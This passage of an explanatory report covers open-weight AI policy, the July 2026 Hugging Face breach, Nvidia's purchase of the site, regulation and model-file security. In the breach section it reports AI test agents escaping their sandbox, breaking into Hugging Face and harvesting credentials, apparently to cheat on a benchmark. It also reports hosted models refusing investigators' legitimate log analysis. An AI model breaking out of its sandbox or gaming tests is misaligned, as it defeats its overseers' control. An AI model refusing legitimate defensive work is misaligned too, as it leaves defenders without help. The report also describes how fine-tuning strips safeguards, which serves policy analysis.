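Methods for protecting a finished model look less promising. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked these methods, the best withstood only several hundred training steps, and the more durable ones tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The 10,000-step result for filtering also comes from the team that built the models, so it deserves some of the same caution. Others can attack those models too, because the team has published them.

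The filtered models are also small. GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or piece the knowledge together from harmless ones. Nobody knows whether filters must become stricter as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues tested text-only models that had not been trained as assistants. Filtering is harder across many languages and for images.

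Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how well a model's safeguards resist removal. Some count the training steps an attack needs, while others count tokens, computing power or human effort. A model that resists an attack may also fail when the attack's settings change slightly. Most studies test only fine-tuning, although people can alter weights in other ways, such as merging two models or compressing one. If developers face a single standard test, they may design safeguards that pass it but resist few other attacks.

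Some developers may publish only part of a model. In a split deployment, the user runs that part and the developer keeps the rest on its own server, where it can watch for misuse before deciding on a full release. Casper and colleagues treat this as a possible intermediate step and note that attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Split deployment would also bring back the supply risk that customers wanted to avoid by downloading the weights, because the model would stop working whenever the developer's server did.

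## The breach and sale of Hugging Face

Most people who download an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, a ten-year-old American company. The site stores each model's files and gives the model a page where its developer can describe what it can do, how it is licensed and how to run it. Users also publish altered versions of other people's models there, along with datasets and small applications. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, which holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it.

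Many Chinese developers also publish their models on ModelScope, a site similar to Hugging Face that Alibaba runs. A company can also keep a copy of a model's files on its own storage, called a private mirror. Without one, its servers may fetch the model from Hugging Face whenever they start up, so an outage there could stop the company from replacing a failed server. Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

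A mirror is cheap compared with the other kinds of insurance described so far. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's newest accelerators to run, but its 1,561 GB of files fit on a single two-terabyte drive. But a mirror doesn't supply new models, and it contains any faults the original had when the company copied it.

### The break-in

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, one of the tests that Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left out the classifiers that normally block such work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through a program called Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and guessed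 that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that two weaknesses allowed the dataset to run its own code on one of the computers that process uploaded datasets. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The intrusion was probably an attempt to cheat on the test, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of its internal datasets but found no evidence that they had altered any public model.

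The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze it with closed models through the developers' services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The investigators switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what they say would usually have taken days.

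Fable 5 had returned from its suspension about two weeks earlier, with a new classifier that blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. The classifier may have contributed to the refusals, but Opus refused too, so the classifier was probably not the only cause. GLM-5.2 was a natural alternative because CAISI's testers had found that it refused openly malicious requests but not technical work on exploits.

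### Do capable open models help defenders more than attackers?

Someone using an AI model to investigate an attack has to show it the commands the attacker used. A safeguard based only on that text cannot reliably distinguish the investigator from the attacker. An attacker can avoid the safeguard by using an open-weight model or a jailbreak, while an honest investigator who relies on a hosted service cannot continue if it blocks the request. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. By running the model in-house, Hugging Face also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

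Technology companies made a broader version of this argument in an open letter that month. They wrote that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed this part in his July statement for Anthropic, saying it was at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more.

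The disagreement is easier to see with a simple model. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose that releasing a model multiplies attempts by a and the success rate by d. Successful attacks then change by a factor of

a × d

If attempted attacks double and better defences cut their success rate by 40%, successful attacks rise by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). If defences instead cut the success rate by 60%, successful attacks fall by a fifth (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either effect for a real release.

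Defenders can lower d quickly in software, because a model that finds a flaw can also help repair it, but in biology d might stay near 1 for years. Amodei counts even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, as a multi-year task. Until a defence is ready, nearly every additional attempt would add to the harm, and a single success could kill far more people than a computer break-in.

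His argument is strong about *d* but does not settle *a*. It does not establish that any current open-weight model would lead to more biological attacks. Supporters of open models have a good case in computer security, but it doesn't carry over to biology, because even if every hospital had a capable model, they would still need a vaccine.

The breach shows that safeguards can lock out a legitimate investigator during an attack and that GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse this log, but it does not settle even the argument about computer security. Reading a log is easier than writing an exploit, so GLM-5.2's lower scores on exploit tests mattered little. The attackers were closed models whose developer had reduced their safeguards for a test, so the breach does not show how often criminals use open-weight models in attacks.

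Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it had its own accelerators and staff who run open models every day, and its business depends on those models being popular. Even so, the company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Vetted access to closed models

A closed developer can avoid blocking investigators by checking who they are in advance. By June, OpenAI was offering approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Hugging Face's log analysis was this kind of work. If OpenAI had already approved the company, a closed model would probably have served it about as well as GLM-5.2.

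OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the attack. In early June, Anthropic had no formal programme and had given no date for one, though it had opened Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments. Other organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. A defender that applies only after a break-in is unlikely to get approval the same weekend.

A small company can apply for vetted access more easily than it can learn to operate eight accelerators. Renting a server for GLM-5.2 for two days would cost only about $1,700 at the price given earlier, but the company would need someone to set up and test the model. An approved user can also get a stronger model than any available for download. The developer can also watch for abuse. OpenAI still forbids approved users to steal data, make or deploy malware, or test systems without permission.

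The main drawback is that the developer still controls the model. Approval can end, and an order like the one in June can switch the model off for everybody. The defender also has to send its logs, possibly with live passwords in them, to an outside company. In this case, the defender might have sent OpenAI a record of an attack by OpenAI's own models before either company knew who was responsible. OpenAI might then have recognised the activity sooner, but it would also have been handling evidence in an investigation of itself.

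A large organisation with security staff can have both, as Hugging Face did after July. For other organisations, wider vetted access would remove much of the lockout problem without giving attackers anything new to download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere", and wider vetted access would not satisfy him because somebody would still choose which defenders qualify.

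### How a model file can run code

The breach was worrying partly because so many people get their models from Hugging Face. An intruder who could replace a popular file there might reach thousands of otherwise unrelated companies. The site therefore contributes to c, the term used earlier for the risk of a common failure, even for customers who use several developers and hosts.

A model file can contain more than the model's weights, which are only numbers. Many older models are saved with pickle, the Python programming language's general method of saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. These instructions can call functions by name, so an attacker can include one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run as soon as somebody loads the file, with the same access to documents and passwords as that person. Recent versions of PyTorch allow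 only approved functions by default, though users can switch this protection off.

Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, which has no instruction for calling a function. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights, with its name, dimensions, number format, and the positions where its data start and end. The rest of the file is weights. If the header describes a block of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the block must be exactly 33,554,432 bytes long, and the loading program can reject the file if it isn't. Barring a bug in that program, loading a safetensors file cannot run an attacker's code.

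The Safetensors format protects only the file that holds the weights. A model with an unusual design may come with Python files that users must run to make it work. In 2026 an impostor published a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool on Hugging Face, where it was available for about 18 hours. Its loader stole browser sessions and stored passwords. The security firm HiddenLayer found six related uploads that imitated other popular models. Safetensors would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face either, because the agents used code supplied with a dataset and commands hidden in its configuration file.

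The safest routine is to accept only safetensors files, refuse any code that comes with them, and first load a new model on a machine with no valuable credentials and no internet connection. If the model can't run without its extra code, someone has to read that code, which is usually short enough for a programmer to check, unlike the weights.

### What a hash proves

Users can check a download with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number, with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Changing one weight in GLM-5.2 changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the hash of a company's download matches the one the developer published, the company can be confident that it has the developer's exact file.

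This works only if the published hash is genuine. An intruder who controls a model's page could replace both the file and the hash displayed beside it, so that the two match. A user is safer with a hash from somewhere the intruder cannot reach, such as the developer's own website or a record the user made before the attack. Anyone who downloaded a file before July can also compare its hash with that of the file now on the site, to check Hugging Face's finding that nobody had altered its models.

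A correct hash is no evidence that a model is harmless. If a developer trained a backdoor into the weights, the hash identifies the backdoored file as reliably as it would a clean one. The fake OpenAI tool had a valid hash, but for a file that OpenAI had not made. Hashes also don't help much with altered versions. Compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware produces a new file with a new hash, and users of that file must trust whoever compressed it as well as the original developer.

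A company that downloads a model once, checks it against an independent hash and then uses its own mirrored copy is protected against later tampering at Hugging Face. It should also keep the previous version in case the new one turns out to be bad.

### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's revenue was roughly $150 million a year, according to Fortune (2026), so the price was about 86 times annual revenue. A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor.

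At that price, Nvidia presumably wants more than Hugging Face's current income. The company would sell more chips if open models spread. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as a way for Nvidia to increase its control over the software and tools around its chips. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models there.

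According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia promised in its filing with the American securities regulator that Hugging Face will stay open to every model developer, that users will go on uploading and downloading what they choose, and that the site will keep supporting other makers' chips. Jensen Huang personally promised that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on or deploy through Hugging Face, although he repeated this on the company's blog. Delangue and his two co-founders are staying, and Delangue told DW that they intend to keep running the site independently.

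Nvidia could keep all four promises and still favour its own chips. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggest that it might make models on the site run fastest on Nvidia hardware. It could do this without meaning to, by testing on its own chips first and fixing problems on them soonest. To a developer using the default settings, an AMD chip would then seem slow or unreliable. The Indian Express also expects rival chip makers to hesitate before relying on a site that Nvidia owns. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) notes that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were all investors in Hugging Face, so those three rivals will profit from the sale.

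A rich owner helps supply resilience by making Hugging Face less likely to run out of money, and Nvidia has promised to spend on reliability and security. But the main store of open models would then belong to the company with about 70% of the accelerator market. A lawsuit, a government order or a change of strategy at Nvidia could affect the supply of both models and chips at once. Customers can limit that risk by keeping mirrors, and ModelScope would remain available. A shared site where a small laboratory can publish a model and expect people to find it would be harder to replace.

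Openness on these terms also carries a safety risk. According to CBS News, a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests, returns more than 8,000 results. These models will presumably stay on the site if Nvidia lets users download whatever they choose. Removing them would make them harder for casual users to find, but people who had already downloaded copies could keep them. An owner that polices the site more for safety also gains more power to remove models for commercial reasons.

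The US Justice Department is looking into the deal. It has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department has also examined Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Specialists had worried about their access to that software too, and Nvidia similarly promised to keep it open. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and may not lead to any action.

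Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 11 November, and the board had reinstated him by 24 November. In between, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern among developers that a new leader might not share his enthusiasm for open models. On 24 November, *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026) still listed the Justice Department's review but included nothing newer than the October report. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

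## The July 2026 letter and the law on releasing weights

Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it will be able to choose which models the site carries, but governments decide whether developers may publish those models at all. In July 2026, American officials were considering restricting Chinese open-weight models, and a large part of the technology industry signed a letter defending open weights.

### How Kimi K3 led to the letter

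The trigger was Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration was weighing sanctions against Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

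Jensen Huang led the response, an open letter dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The first version had two dozen signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed over the following weekend. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 signatories, but not Anthropic.

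Many signatories would profit if open models spread. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, whoever developed them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers on which customers can run downloaded models. But Google also sells its own closed models, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so both also have a financial interest in closed models. DoorDash, which uses many Chinese models, signed too. OpenAI's reason for signing is less obvious, because it depends on selling access to closed models. But it gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

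David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its sales of closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out that Google and OpenAI still depend on the same business model.

### What Amodei accepts and what he disputes

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic, accepting much of the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

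The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers, clouds, chips and applications. Amodei agrees, "at least for some use cases". The 40 hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are good evidence for competition among clouds. The claim about chips is weaker, because a customer who downloads a model and wants to switch chips also needs kernels that run it well on the new hardware.

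Amodei also agrees that open weights give customers more control. The signatories want companies to be free to keep their own data, adapt a model to their work and run it where they like, without being locked into one provider. Airbnb gave the House committees a similar reason for using Qwen.

The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in too few hands. Amodei doesn't answer this directly, and his company's June shutdown supports their argument. But open weights prevent only some shared failures. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many applications use the same few base models, a flaw in one model can make all those applications fail together.

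The main dispute is over whether broad scrutiny makes models safer. The signatories compare models to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it, and they expect a broad community to find flaws in models and develop safeguards. Amodei denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and he disputes the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders.

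The comparison with software is only partly right, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says open systems are easier to evaluate. That is true of measuring what a model can do, but much less true of ruling out a hidden trigger.

Security also varies widely among open-weight models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Publishing weights therefore did not make DeepSeek's weakness inevitable.

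The two sides differ most over the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. His position is stronger for the most dangerous capabilities, because by the time a harm has been demonstrated, the weights that caused it are already on thousands of disks. The signatories' position is stronger for ordinary models, because mistakenly restricting one would certainly deprive people of something useful, while mistakenly releasing one would do little damage.

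### Why a ban on business use would miss attackers

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. It could do this without publishing its models or selling them to American companies. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services.

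His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He writes that open-weight models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, wherever they come from. But the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. A rule that only such businesses follow would make DoorDash replace its models without stopping a criminal from using his copy.

This argument is convincing about attackers, but it leaves out the risk to businesses that use the models. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even if it was irrelevant to the task. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked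 for the US government. A business that stopped using these models would avoid that risk.

Neither finding proves sabotage. Training a model to avoid political subjects might degrade its work whenever those subjects come up, and the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor. The findings are a stronger argument for keeping certain models out of government work than for a general ban.

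Brookings opposes a ban because it would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home. A ban on models would also be much harder to enforce than a tariff, because a model is a file and, unlike a car, doesn't have to pass through customs at a port.

### Distillation

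American officials and Anthropic also accuse Chinese developers of using American models to build their own. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Distillation saves computing power because the other company has already carried out the long process that produced good answers.

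Companies often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. Anthropic alleges "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against Claude. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese labs using fraudulent accounts. In September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned about Chinese distillation.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot had little time to do it. Fable 5 was available to the public for three days in June and then from 1 July, and government testers had assessed Kimi K3 by 23 July. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last stage of Kimi K3's training, but they can hardly explain how Moonshot built a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

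Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He still attributes a large part of their progress to distillation, because it lets them build much better models than their supply of chips would ordinarily allow. Critics reply that distillation is standard practice and that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

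The letter and Amodei's statement largely agree on the remedy. The letter's signatories distinguish distillation from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for the latter, wording that Amodei endorses. It would be sensible to draw the line at fraudulent accounts, because they involve deception whether or not learning from another model's answers is acceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese companies over distillation.

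Sanctions could punish Moonshot but would not remove anything from Kimi K3's weights. If distillation is as important as Amodei believes, a crackdown that ended it would also affect the companies that rely on Chinese models, because future releases would be worse or arrive later. American developers could fill the gap, but the Manhattan Institute reports that the leading ones keep even their older models private, partly because they fear distillation.

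### What the European exemption covers

The European Union's AI Act already covers open-weight models. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the Union if they are based outside it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from these three duties, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

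To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The Open Source Initiative also requires the training code and enough information to rebuild the data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence fails if it allows only research, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate licence for some commercial purposes.

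The exemption disappears if a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a less heavily trained model. The threshold is easy to calculate roughly, because each active parameter requires about six operations for every token in the training data:

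operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the threshold, so the Swiss universities can probably keep the exemption. GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

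Kimi K3 is a good test of both conditions. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which probably disqualifies the model under the Commission's guidelines. Most Chinese developers use more permissive licences. The Manhattan Institute found that, among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carried one of two standard permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

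A permissive licence might not have helped Moonshot anyway. If Kimi K3 activates the same share of its parameters as GLM-5.2, about 5%, it uses about 150 billion at a time. Training it on just 15 trillion tokens would then take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold. Moonshot may have used a smaller share, but a model of that size would stay below the threshold only with unusually few active parameters or unusually little training data.

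A developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code stresses work before release and clear warnings to users because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The duty to protect against theft has little effect once a developer has made the weights public.

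The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the Union, wherever the developer is based, and a free download can count as an offer. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine matters more to a company with European customers than to one that earns nothing there. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but this would stop only official downloads.

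A European company that modifies a downloaded model can become responsible for it. According to the Commission's guidelines, this usually happens only if the additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company that fine-tunes Kimi K3 on its support calls would use far less. Most of the legal responsibility could therefore fall on a developer in Beijing, where the Commission can barely enforce the law, and very little on the European company running the model.

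### American policy since 2024

The United States has considered similar rules and mostly decided against them. A 2023 executive order from President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the NTIA recommended that the government learn to monitor the risks so that it could act later.

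President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to publish them. A year later his administration was discussing sanctions and bans, though only for Chinese models. According to Amodei, it had also begun to favour safety tests before release.

The bill most directly about open weights is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House subcommittee passed on 1 September 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to identify what discourages people from using American open models and help American companies overcome those obstacles. The department would also have to compare leading models from foreign adversaries with American ones and publish the results (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Its assessments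 would cover the models' security, censorship, safeguards and ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Evans's office, the bill would not ban any model or require developers to test their models.

Global Times says the bill sets a double standard, because the government would promote American models and publicise only the risks of foreign ones. This is a reasonable complaint about the safety assessments. If an American open model had weak safeguards and could help somebody make a weapon, it would deserve the same warning as a foreign one.

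The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January, and somebody would then have to introduce it again. It still needed to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, having won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

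Democratic leaders are more interested in other AI bills. Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act first. The act would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

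Lawmakers often seem to have hosted services in mind when they draft rules for AI. The bill's revenue test would exclude most open-weight models, because developers rarely earn that much from weights they give away. A developer that did earn enough to be covered would find it very hard to publish weights, because it could not comply fully without a way to shut down other people's copies.

### Proposals for conditional release

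Several proposals would permit some releases and delay or prevent others. Amodei proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempting the less capable models of startups and universities. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, which means the Chinese government would have to take part.

A Just Security article by a former State Department official proposes starting with tests the United States can run without China's permission. CAISI would evaluate Chinese models quickly and publish its findings. It could do a lot with $60 million a year, but money is not the only obstacle. The author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department did not release the results for months.

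The government would next turn the tests into voluntary standards. Cloud companies and large customers might adopt them first, and federal contracts could later make them compulsory. If a model failed, the Commerce Department could use its existing powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting it. The department has used these powers against a single supplier, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and against a category of products, Chinese internet-connected cars. A hosting ban would work better than a ban on use, because there are far fewer hosts than users. It would also hurt small companies more than large ones, because it would remove the easy alternative to running a model themselves.

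Tiered release would sort models by risk. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. Toh and Jain propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier use. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a model of modest capability that can acquire resources and start copies of itself might go into the top tier, where nobody could download it.

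Toh and Jain would like an international body to define the tiers, as the Internet Engineering Task Force defines the rules computers use to communicate. But companies follow internet standards because their products otherwise wouldn't work with anyone else's. A developer that ignored an agreed limit on releases would have no such technical problem and might win customers from those that obeyed.

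American competition law makes it risky for rival companies to coordinate, and leading AI labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats such as distillation. The Manhattan Institute's proposal would require labs that use this protection to publish capable open-weight models in return, on a predictable schedule and each after an independent risk evaluation.

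This is the only one of these proposals aimed directly at the supply of future models. A schedule would help companies such as DoorDash plan, because they cannot know whether Alibaba or Meta will publish a better model next year. The institute admits that few models may be suitable, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the labs' valuable methods. The schedule slips if an evaluator rejects a model, so regular releases are least certain when models become dangerous.

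In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published the framework they had written with Z.ai at Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, but should release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of red ones.

The developer has to judge a model by the worst version a well-resourced attacker could make of it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also ask whether society could cope with that version, so the same model could move from yellow to green after hospitals and software companies improve their defences. They want a stricter limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can still correct a mistake in a closed model.

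The framework's yellow zone is less demanding in practice. The framework cites the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, saying that Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai, which helped write the framework, had announced in advance that the delay would last two weeks. A staged release that always ends in full publication on a fixed date gives defenders some notice, but it doesn't control who gets the model.

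The proposals differ in whom they could bind:

| Rule or proposal | Developer abroad | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Faces fines if it offers the model in the Union | The Commission can stop official downloads |
| Testing all capable models (Anthropic) | Complies if its own government takes part | Tests can warn users |
| Published tests, then hosting limits (Just Security) | Loses American hosts | American hosts stop serving them |
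| Three access tiers (Toh and Jain) | Complies if its government adopts the tiers | No effect on existing copies |
| Release schedule (Manhattan Institute) | Has no duty, but faces more competition | Users may switch to newer models |
| Three risk zones (Tse and colleagues) | Decides for itself; Z.ai helped write them | Websites can remove copies |

None of these measures reaches private copies, but governments and companies can still make published weights harder to find or run. Tse and colleagues want sites such as Hugging Face to check who downloads risky models, though they note that restrictions often disappear when users upload altered versions. Nvidia's promise that users may keep downloading what they choose would make such checks awkward. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight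 Models*, 2026). Those controls act mainly on chips and on models not yet published.

That leaves the months before release, when only the developer and its own government have the final say, and for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that government is China's. A Chinese national standards committee already recommends that developers and open-source communities specify prohibited uses and tell users about risks, but its recommendations can't block a release. Amodei thinks Beijing might accept limited cooperation on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten China too. Beijing has less reason to agree on hacking, because a model that alarms American testers could be useful to Chinese intelligence.

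## PyTorch and the risks of shared software

A company with its own copy of Kimi K3 still needs software to run it, and most of that software comes from projects that rival companies maintain together. PyTorch is the most important of them. According to a figure from Amazon in Infobae's *Google y Amazon lanzaron herramientas para que los programadores de IA dejen* (2026), developers write 85% of AI applications with it. Shared software can make it easier to switch away from Nvidia's chips, but an attacker who corrupts one shared package can reach thousands of otherwise unrelated companies.

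### Who owns and pays for PyTorch

Meta released PyTorch in 2016 and gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in September 2022. The founding members were AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the Linux Foundation (2022), and more than 2,400 people had contributed code by then. Under the division PyTorch (2022) set out at the time of the move, a board of member companies makes the business decisions, while individual maintainers, the programmers who approve changes to the code, make the technical ones. Paying for a board seat therefore doesn't give a company the power to change the code.

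But it can gain influence by employing the people who write the code. Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help*, a Reuters report from December 2025, describes PyTorch as still heavily supported by Meta, which has its own director of PyTorch engineering.

Members of the PyTorch Foundation pay yearly fees. The Linux Foundation states in the membership agreement that it relies on renewals to plan its budget, so losing several large members at once would hurt its finances. That looks unlikely at present. Sixteen companies joined in 2025 and nine more organisations in October 2026, including the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale, according to PyTorch's *Announcements*. The PyTorch Foundation has also added the serving program vLLM and the Safetensors file format to its projects.

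If the foundation ran out of money, PyTorch's licence would still let anyone copy the code and continue developing it. Users would lose the people who test new versions and fix faults, but their existing software would keep working.

Rivals share PyTorch because each earns its money elsewhere. Nvidia wants the most popular framework to run best on its chips. Google, Amazon and AMD need it to run well on theirs, or few customers will try those chips. Meta buys and designs several kinds of chip, and its PyTorch director, Jana van Greunen, says, "We cannot be constrained by a single hardware architecture".

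### From model code to a chip

Attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones, shows how a framework reaches a chip. For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of d numbers. Stacking the lists for all the tokens gives three tables, Q, K and V, and the operation is

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

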